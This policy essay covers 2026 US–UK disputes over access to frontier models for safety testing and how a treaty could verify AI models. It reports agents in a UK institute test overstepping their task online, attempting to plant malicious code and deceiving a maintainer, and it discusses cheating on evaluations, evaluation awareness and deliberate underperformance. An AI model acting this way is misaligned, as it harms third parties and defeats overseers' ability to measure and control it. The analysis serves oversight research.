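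The US and UK institutes' results for new American models have appeared separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists the American and British hacking evaluations under different headings, and the UK institute published its own findings on GPT-5.5 and on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

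## 2026: the US government blocks and restores British access

In May 2026 the US institute signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK institute dealt with the companies separately. It announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May, covering tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards, and had extended an older one with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

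In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. In September Anthropic released a later model in the series, Mythos 5.1, and did not give it to the institute.

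### White House control of new models

Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their most powerful models before a wider release. Anthropic gave Mythos to a few partners through a cybersecurity scheme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar consortium called Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations got access. A repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), attributes this to two people familiar with the matter and also says the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), both companies' partner lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle.

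The White House disputed this. One official told CNBC that it did not approve private companies' releases, and the administration called participation voluntary. The two accounts can both be true, because a company can be legally free to refuse a request and still think refusing is unwise, especially when the same government is deciding how to regulate it.

In early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether it had any rules on foreign testers.

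### The incident at the UK institute

In the last week of July, the UK institute lost control of a test comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent can practise an attack. Staff did 122 runs with seven models across the two ranges. In ten of those runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI disclosed this in August in its *Incident Report* (2026).

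The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused to accept it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

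Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came in a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's. That is about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of one long effort by a single agent.

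The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download the tools a real attacker would have, so they did not break out of their test environment. As a trusted tester, it had also been able to switch off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests. Nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the intended route seem impossible, but this explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in runs with sound instructions.

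UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but both show that agents look for routes their testers did not intend.

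General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The behaviour had been going on for up to three days because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. The institute told GitHub, where most of the activity took place, contacted others who were affected, and planned an outside review by METR. Some commentators were suspicious of that summer's incidents, including ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions a theory that they were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. This is hard to believe of the British case, because a government body published a 35-page technical report on its own mistakes.

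The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them:

- **Internet access:** Staff would have to justify giving agents access each time, and finer controls would limit what an agent could reach.
- **Live monitoring:** A system would watch each evaluation as it ran and could flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Test design:** Staff would assume that a capable model might exceed its instructions and would limit the possible damage in advance. They would also check that each task could be solved by the intended route.

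On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that these changes were in place and that most evaluation work could resume that week. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the changes, which the institute called the first phase of the work.

An inspectorate would run the same risk. To find out what a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and give it realistic tools, so for a few days they may be running a more dangerous version than any customer can buy. If something goes wrong, the people affected may live in a country that has no part in the inspection.

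### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The UK institute did not have access at first, as its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates White House policy on computer security. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, summarises the Politico story and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

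A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported the second reason. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

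That last claim is hard to reconcile with events earlier in the year. The UK institute had Mythos Preview in April and was running Mythos 5 without its cyber classifiers in July. Bloomberg reported that the US government had at some point in 2026 blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, but the block evidently did not keep Mythos 5 from the British testers, or not for long. The official may have meant only that American testers always went first. If so, the policy could have existed for months with little effect on British access, provided the American tests finished early enough.

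Ross Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before the request became public. If the UK institute did not already have these models, it had missed the chance to test them before release. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had reportedly not submitted a model.

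The request would have affected models on general sale differently from restricted ones. British testers can use a model on general sale like any other customer, but only with all the filters on and too late to influence the release. They cannot use a model offered only to selected American organisations, so the institute depended entirely on Anthropic and the US government for access to Mythos 5.1.

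Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly opposed the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026; "The US gave way to Britain and allowed AI models to be sent to it for testing") cites Politico as saying that the companies raised no objection. It also mentions President Trump's remark that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The official who spoke to Politico did not mention this as a motive.

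The reason given to Politico for the request did not involve the July incident and would have applied to any foreign tester, however careful. The incident may still have contributed, since an American official might well have hesitated to send Mythos 5.1 to a laboratory where Mythos 5 had just acted against real people. It also reduced the dispute's immediate effect. The UK institute had paused its most dangerous cyber tests until the end of September, so it could not have run them on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had sent the model.

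### The British response and the reversal

In public, the British government did little more than confirm what had happened. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, the day of the new releases. The main British effort was private. Butcher (2026), drawing on the Telegraph in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

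On 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give the UK institute early access to their models without coming into conflict with the White House. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in the Straits Times, presents the reversal as a sign of a softer American position on international safety work. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

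According to Butcher, the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so either the restriction was wider than Politico knew or the new permission was meant to settle the matter for all three companies. Butcher also writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but Politico and Reuters wrote that it had asked them to. "Asked" is better supported, since nobody has pointed to a legal order.

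After the reversal, the two governments still disagreed about how to regulate AI companies. Narayan was due to warn in a speech in London the next day that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Burnham had promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. Trump preferred to let American developers largely police themselves, although on 9 October his new AI task force had told them to report security incidents involving their models.

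The British record on new American models in 2026 was therefore uneven.

| Model | What the UK institute is known to have had |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Access for safety testing; findings six days after the announcement |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Access with cyber classifiers switched off |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access at first |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | White House asked the companies to withhold them until American tests were complete |
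| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Findings published on 28 September; timing of access unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (by December) | Tested on the institute's hardest cyber range; timing of access unclear |

The UK institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra came out during the dispute. In simulations, the model attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The July incident involved the same kind of behaviour outside a simulation. The publication does not show that OpenAI ignored the White House's request, because the institute could have tested a version that was already public or one it had received before the request.

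The latest evidence that the institute can get new models dates from 2 December. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range the institute had built. That fits the Telegraph's account of restored access, but the evidence would be stronger if the tests were known to have taken place before release.

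### Moving the American testers closer to the White House

The US institute also changed that autumn, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials from the Commerce Department to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the plan, which did not name the officials.

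They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier. A White House official said there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. Also in October, Trump assigned the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's AI policy.

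Cairncross matters most to Britain because his office had asked the companies to withhold their models from the UK institute, and under the plan senior officials of that institute's American partner would report to him. In 2024 the British testers had worked with a unit of a standards laboratory, whose staff could discuss error bars and faulty tools with them without much involvement from superiors. Working contacts continued until at least July 2026, when the two institutes published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It is doubtful that such contacts can preserve British access if the decision lies with an office whose main duty is to protect American networks.

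The move has some advantages. In 2026 a test result could affect within days who was allowed to use a model, and officials close to the decision can explain what a score does and does not mean. They could also argue for British access more effectively than a unit in another department. But the move also makes them less independent. If an institute's leaders answer to people who must also promote American AI, a foreign government has more reason to want its own test of the same model.

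### American systems first, or a second tester

The American argument is strongest for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Whoever has such a model first can repair those flaws or exploit them. If the US government spends two weeks testing the model and warning the operators of power grids and banks, those operators are safer when others get it. Each additional recipient adds a way for the model or its findings to leak early. The July incident partly supports this argument, because the UK institute was careful and experienced and its tests still reached the public internet.

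But the same reasoning applies to Britain, whose hospitals and banks use much of the same software and need early warning just as much. Keeping the model from a trusted ally also does little to protect it if others can steal it from the company. Geoffrey Irving, by then the UK institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

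The two institutes' own record is also good evidence for the value of a second tester. Each government's tests of o1 found something that the other's missed, and in 2025 British testers found jailbreaks that OpenAI then patched. Developers can act on such findings much more easily before release than after it. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, argues on more political grounds in The Star that companies should not "mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should check it. American testers could also do that job, but British voters have no say over them.

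The two aims conflict mainly because time is short. If the US institute had insisted on testing the upgraded Claude first in 2024 and taken ten days, the British team would probably have had no more than two days left before the release. A rule that Americans test first is reasonable if it comes with a deadline, or if the company delays the release until both have finished. Without either, Britain could easily end up testing after the release. Politico's account mentions no deadline, and the models launched on 22 September show that even a short delay by one side can matter.

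The two governments could also have divided the work by risk. American testers could have run the most sensitive hacking tests alone for the first week while British testers examined biological safeguards, which have little to do with the security of American networks. The request, as reported, covered the whole model, so it was broader than the stated reason required.

### What a host state can do when access is voluntary

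The host state was the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. It stopped a foreign government from testing their models by asking the companies not to allow it, and Anthropic at least seems to have complied. The US did not pass a law, withdraw from an agreement or, as far as anyone has reported, threaten a penalty.

Britain had no formal grounds for complaint. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 memorandum guaranteed it access to unreleased models, and the companies' 2023 promises were voluntary. A treaty could give inspectors a right of access, and other members could then at least call a refusal a breach.

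Britain got its access back because it had influence in Washington. It is a close ally with a well-funded institute whose work the companies value, and a minister could raise the matter privately. The UK institute's agreements with Australia and Germany on evaluation and AI safety, made in May and June, were no substitute because neither government could provide access to an American model. A country with less influence would probably have waited longer than 17 days, and a rival such as China would have had little hope of gaining access by lobbying.

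The stated reason would also cause trouble for an inspectorate, because a government that wanted time to hide a violation would make the same request as one that honestly wanted to repair its own networks first. British officials could more or less trust the American explanation, since nobody suspected the US of concealing a forbidden model, but inspectors checking a rival's compliance would need some way to limit the delay or to make sure that the company could not alter the model while they waited.

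The White House allowed the companies to share their models again, but nothing in the October reports suggests that the United States gave up the power it had used. It could make another request before the next release.

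## What a treaty inspection must establish that the 2024 tests did not

Treaty inspectors would need more than scores like those the US and UK institutes produced in 2024. If a treaty set a limit of 40% on a set of hacking challenges and a model scored 30%, inspectors would still need to know whether the company gave them the model it uses, whether it has a stronger one elsewhere, and whether the score reflects the model's full ability. They would also need a way to gain access if someone refused it.

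Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the job of checking rules on large-scale AI into four parts:

- confirming that a company's declarations about its models are accurate
- testing whether the declared models follow the rules
- checking that known data centres are not doing undeclared work
- looking for data centres that nobody has declared

The 2024 tests covered one part, the testing of declared models, and contributed little to the other three. That matters because a country that wants to cheat will choose the easiest way. If inspectors would catch a violation 90% of the time in three parts and 10% of the time in the fourth, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 10%.

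### Is it the right model?

US AISI and UK AISI had to take the companies' word for which model they were testing. Their report on the upgraded Claude gives its release date as 22 October in the introduction and 10 October in the methods. This is probably a slip, since the model's label in Anthropic's system contains the date 22 October, but readers cannot settle it from the report, which identifies the model only by name, label and date. The institutes are similarly inconsistent about o1, which they describe as a version "released on Dec 5, 2024" but also as an early version without all the protections planned for the public one.

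Nobody suspects either company of releasing a different model from the one tested, but a treaty inspector would have to rule that out, and could start with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size, such as a model's weights, into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A company can therefore give inspectors the hash without revealing the weights. If the hash at release matches the one from the test, the two files are identical.

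A matching hash does not prove that the company is using that file. It could hash the weak model that inspectors tested and serve its customers from a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to close this gap with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose contents the chip's owner should not be able to read or alter:

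1. The chip loads the model into the sealed area and computes a hash of the weights and of the code that runs them.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone can check the signature, but only that chip can produce it.
3. Inspectors run their tests and keep the signed hash.
4. After release, the chips that serve customers sign hashes in the same way, and inspectors compare them with the first.

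The hash has to cover the code because some safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, are separate from the weights. If a company removed a filter after the test, a hash of the weights alone would still match.

Small, legitimate changes are harder to deal with, because any adjustment to the weights changes the hash completely. Companies often adjust a model between outside testing and release, as OpenAI did with o1. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model is the tested one with only limited changes. Inspectors would then have to decide how much change to allow, and METR's experience with o1 suggests that even a change to the software around a model could matter a great deal.

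A government that owns the chips can also attack them. If it extracts a chip's secret key, it can sign any hash. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's version of this technology was not designed to resist advanced physical attacks and in 2024 worked on only one chip at a time. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind, according to Baker and colleagues. The technology is already useful between parties that trust each other. The UK institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, an open-source group, to run confidential safety tests.

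A cheaper check is to repeat some of the tests on the public model after release. The institutes planned more extensive tests of Claude after its release, which could have served this purpose. The check is weaker against a dishonest company. Baker and colleagues note that the company might recognise inspectors by their questions or network addresses and manipulate the results, for instance by sending the inspectors' requests to the approved model.

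### Are there models that nobody declared?

Each joint report covers only one model submitted by its developer and older public models used for comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should also cover the AI systems a company uses internally, because these can cause harm without reaching a customer. If a treaty covered only released models, a state could avoid inspection of its most dangerous model by not releasing it.

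Inspectors cannot find a hidden model by testing the ones they have been shown, so most proposals would have them look for the chips needed to train it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into each AI chip should, at random moments, save a copy of whatever part of a model is in the chip's memory and record its hash. The owner would also keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a training record that accounts for it, and the two sides would check that record together without exposing the owner's secrets.

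Shavit estimates how many chips inspectors would need to examine. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and somebody uses about 1,270 of them for 30 days to train a forbidden model with 10^25 computing operations. If each chip saves a copy once every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips involved will hold evidence, or roughly 1,210 in all. The chance that one randomly chosen chip holds evidence is then q = 0.000121, and the chance that s chips all miss it is

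(1 − q)^s.

To get this below 10%, inspectors need to examine about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector examines 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The number of inspectors depends heavily on the assumptions. Inspectors would need about a tenth as many checks for a training run ten times as large, but twice as many if the number of chips in the world doubled. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so the world total has probably passed 10 million. The method also fails for chips that inspectors do not know about, which is why Shavit wants governments to track chips from the factory.

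Other proposals would monitor data centres from the outside. Baker and colleagues suggest power meters and devices that record the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can check whether a company's declared work accounts for all the computing it did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, for when the two sides have no processor they both trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did, but they would still have to decide whether the treaty allowed it. Whistleblowers are another source of evidence. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its Gemini models. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret, though AI could reduce the number of people needed.

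*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) identifies secret data centres as the most difficult problem. Some important research needs very little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small.

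Scher includes outside model tests among 28 ways to check a ban on frontier AI research. If a country has agreed to stop improving its models, a new model that is much better than the last may mean somebody has broken the ban. Scher considers this a reason to investigate further, not proof of a violation, because nobody can predict very well how much ability a given amount of computing and research will produce. The institutes' practice of retesting older models alongside new ones would suit this comparison.

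### Did the test show everything the model can do?

The institutes tested both models only briefly and expected users to find ways of getting more out of them. Their scores are therefore better evidence of what the models could do than of what they could not. This makes it easier for inspectors to prove a violation than to prove compliance. If a treaty bans models that can carry out a certain kind of attack, inspectors can prove a violation by getting a model to do it. If they fail, the model may still be able to do it with better instructions or tools. Scher notes that nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on a model's abilities, and any score also has sampling error.

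Under a treaty, a company might also want its model to score low. The institutes treated o1's formatting errors as a technical fault, and they were surely right, but a company that had to stay under a limit could cause the same errors on purpose and call them a bug. It could also train the model to fail certain tasks.

The model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

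It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, looked at hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. Models suspected a test in 19% of cases that called for a single response and 6% of cases where they acted over many steps. Most of the cases where a model suspected a test came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely 24% of the time when it suspected a test and 39% of the time when it did not. The two other models with downloadable weights showed the same tendency. This could mean that suspicion makes models more careful, or that the more obviously dangerous tasks also look more like tests. In one case, a model wrote that it was in a simulated test, considered refusing to pour a liquid, and poured it anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2026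 research that found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested.

Inspectors could not rely on a model's output to show whether it had recognized a possible test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites evidence that what a model learned about tests during training may make it act more safely in them, even when its reasoning doesn't mention a test.

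Most of this research is about whether models behave safely, whereas a treaty would often limit what they are able to do. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that knows its abilities are being tested may deliberately underperform or cheat to get a higher score. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment on underperformance in which researchers invented a dangerous-capability test, told a model that a high score would lead its developer to modify it, and instructed it to do badly without revealing this. For comparison, they also gave it tasks with no mention of the test. They point out that underperformance is hard to detect because a model's true ability may be unknown. The experiment is not evidence that models underperform unprompted, since the researchers told the model to do so, but a government could give its own model the same instruction before inspectors arrived.

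Deeper access to the model would help inspectors. In 2025 researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Inspectors would need access to the model's internals to do this, and neither joint report mentions such access. Scher and Thiergart add that good tests may require inspectors to train the model further. Even then, they think it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

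### What if the company or its government refuses?

A treaty could give inspectors the right of entry that the British testers lacked in 2024 and 2026, but past treaties suggest the right may be hard to use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can visit any facility in a member state at short notice, and the state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right, so nobody knows what would happen if a major power wanted to keep a site closed. The IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot enforce its findings alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that a similar agency for AI would have the same limits.

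Narrower rights have worked between rivals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the New START treaty, which provided for 18 inspections a year in the US and Russia. Inspectors had specific tasks, such as counting the warheads on a missile.

Wasil and colleagues examine ten verification methods and sort them partly by whether they need the suspected country's consent. Without consent, governments can study satellite images, electricity use, customs records and payments, and encourage whistleblowers, but they cannot inspect a data centre or an AI company. If the country refuses, other countries might therefore know that a large data centre exists but have little idea what the models inside it can do.

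Much depends on the consequences of a refusal. Shavit would treat it as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That is reasonable when a company has no good reason to refuse, but an innocent party might also hesitate, because AI companies have trade secrets to protect and governments have security concerns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a tougher rule. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance that AI chips are not being used for banned work, the owner must switch them off, and it must be confirmed through inspections or another approved method that they stay off.

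This rule would make delay expensive for the inspected country. In September 2026 the delay mainly hurt the British testers, while the American companies could keep selling their models. Under the draft treaty, the companies would have had an expensive data centre sitting idle. But the rule still requires monitoring to confirm that the chips are off, so a country could defeat it by ending all cooperation. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest gradual steps, from a request for clarification to more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties.

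Research on inspection technology is further along than research on refusals to allow inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, examines ways to track and inspect AI chips but deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

### How published proposals use inspectors and testers

Most proposals give inspectors several jobs, of which testing models is a small part.

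| Proposal | Who inspects | Main checks | Role of model tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Governments or an international body | Random samples of AI chips and records of training runs | A treaty could limit scores on chosen tests |
| Wasil and colleagues | National or international inspectors | Data centres, chip factories and AI companies | Inspectors would check that companies test properly |
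| Scher and Thiergart | Other countries or international inspectors | Location of chips, large training runs, authenticity of model tests | One of three main subjects |
| Baker and colleagues | Another government or a third party | Declared and undeclared computing | Show whether declared models follow the rules |
| Brundage and colleagues | Private auditors | A company's safety and security as a whole | One part of a wider audit |
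| Scher | A treaty body, perhaps staffed by member countries | Secret projects, declared companies and chip use | A reason to investigate further |

Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to visit AI companies, interview staff and possibly review code, but leave to future work how inspectors would verify that companies had run the required tests. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could watch the company's researchers run the tests if secure hardware is not good enough. The inspectors would still need enough access to be sure the researchers were testing the right model, which would increase the risk of leaks.

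Baker and colleagues compare three ways to run such tests. Fixed software leaks the least information but cannot adapt to an unexpected result. Human auditors can invent a new test in response, as the institutes' staff did in 2024 when they gave Claude hints on tasks it had failed. But they also learn things the company wants to keep secret. AI auditors might adapt as humans do and leak less, because someone could erase their memory afterwards, but Baker and colleagues were unsure in 2025 when AI auditors would be reliable enough.

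### The case for the joint tests as a prototype

Any treaty that limits what models can do needs people who can measure those abilities. Chip inspectors can establish how much computing a company used to train a model, but not whether the model helps people make weapons. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring companies to test a powerful model for risks to international security before they deploy it widely. The US and UK institutes did something close to this, under deadlines and on models that companies were about to sell.

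The institutes also practised making model tests effective, which may take the longest to develop. Scher and Thiergart regard this as a long-term scientific problem, and the security of the tests as a set of mostly narrow technical ones. The institutes learned how to find broken tools, choose reference models and check automatic graders, and a treaty team would need the same skills whatever the politics. Baker and colleagues list collaborations between AI safety institutes among the possible pilot programmes for verification.

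The main objection is that nobody tried to deceive the institutes. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, then attacks by world-class experts to find weaknesses, and only then wide adoption. The joint tests got no further than a pilot. The two governments could go further without involving a rival by asking a company to submit several models, some of which it had secretly trained to underperform or swapped for weaker ones, and counting how many of the altered models the testers caught. The result would give an inspectorate an estimate of how often its methods fail against a dishonest company, which the 2024 tests could not provide.

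### The case against the comparison

The US and UK could run their tests easily because they had little need for verification. They trusted each other and the companies, and no treaty limit gave anyone a reason to cheat. Scher and Thiergart wrote in the month the Claude results came out that outside tests relied almost entirely on trust that developers were not acting adversarially. Rivals need verification because they don't trust each other, and they would suspect each other's inspectors of spying. Success between allies may therefore reveal very little about the cases where an inspectorate would matter most.

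Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. The best current practice reaches the first. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth, and rival states would probably demand that. Neither the third nor the fourth level was feasible in January 2026.

Even with better relations, AI inspectors would also face a problem that nuclear inspectors do not, because a model may detect that it is being tested and change its answers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts developed equipment that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. A missile gives off the same neutrons whether or not it is being inspected.

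Some of these problems have good answers. The missile treaties are evidence that rivals will accept intrusive inspections when they want the other side's compliance badly enough. An inspectorate could also give the most adversarial work to specialists other than the model testers. If chip inspectors had confirmed which model was running and found no sign of another, the testers could do much the same work as the institutes did in 2024. They could also treat a high score as evidence of a violation and a low score as inconclusive.

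These replies do not solve the problem of underperformance. Even if inspectors have the right model, its owner may have trained it to fail their tests. A treaty that limited the computing used for training would avoid this problem, because inspectors could check compliance from chips and records without measuring the model's abilities. If the treaty instead limited abilities, a low score would be weak evidence of compliance until testers had shown they could reliably catch a model trained to hide what it can do.

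## Staffing a multinational inspection team

An inspectorate would need people skilled enough to bring out everything a model can do, and most of them work in the few countries and companies that build frontier models. It would also need inspectors whom rival states trust, and those states would be most suspicious of people from the same countries and companies. UNSCOM, the first UN weapons inspection body in Iraq, faced this conflict in the 1990s, and it helped cause the organisation's closure.

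### The work the tests required

US AISI and UK AISI did six kinds of work when they tested Claude and o1 in 2024. UK AISI's accident in July 2026 showed that a seventh, security, was necessary.

- Agent engineers connected the model to its tools and repaired the set-up when o1 kept making formatting errors.
- Task designers wrote hacking challenges and rated their difficulty.
- Subject experts, including the reviewers from CISA and the NSA, judged how much a result mattered in the real world.
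- Transcript reviewers read what an agent had done, to tell a lack of ability from a broken tool.
- Auditors marked a sample of answers by hand to check the automatic graders.
- Report writers combined two governments' results in one document.
- Security staff watch the tests as they run and can stop them.

Reading the test transcripts alone takes weeks. Ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench challenges produce 400 transcripts per model, each with up to 100 messages. At 20 minutes per transcript, one reviewer would need 133 hours, or almost 17 eight-hour days, to get through one set of hacking tests on one model. A second full run, like the one US AISI and UK AISI (2024) needed for o1, would add another 400 transcripts.

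Published staff figures cover whole institutes, such as the UK institute's technical staff of over 100, so they give little idea of how many people one test takes. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the UK institute with drawing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. They call these staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. A new international body would compete for the same people.

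### Nuclear inspectors and the right to refuse them

The IAEA chose early on to employ its inspectors itself. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), its Board of Governors, on which member states sit, decided in June of that year that the director general would appoint all professional inspection officers as agency staff, once the Board had approved them. Governments therefore had a say in who was hired but did not pay the inspectors' salaries.

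The inspected state has a say too. The IAEA's model agreement for countries without nuclear weapons sets out the procedure:

1. The director general sends the state the inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse.
3. If it accepts, the director general can designate that person as one of the inspectors for that country.
4. The state may still object at any later time, and the agency must then propose somebody else.
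5. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board.

The agreement doesn't require the state to give a reason, and it sets no limit on the number of objections. Iran has used this right against people who knew its programme well. In 2010 it objected to two inspectors who had recently worked there, and the agency's director general said he had learned of this "with great regret" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*). In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse its decision to stop accepting several experienced inspectors (IAEA, 2024).

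A state could do more damage with the same right under an AI treaty, because fewer people can do the work. If an inspection needs four agent engineers and the state has accepted only six, three objections are enough to stop it. A 30-day wait would also be too long once a model was ready, since the institutes had at most 12 days with Claude before its release. An inspectorate would need a long list of people accepted in advance, and a treaty could limit how many of them a state may strike off each year.

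Two other IAEA rules would work badly for AI inspections. The agency normally gives the state the inspectors' names between a day and a week before a visit, whereas AI companies had agreed not to ask individual British testers to identify themselves. A company that knew the names could more easily recognise the inspectors' accounts and treat them differently. Nuclear inspectors also may not operate a plant and must ask its operator to do so. AI inspectors need to run the model themselves, because they can't rely on a company's engineers to bring out an ability the company wants to hide.

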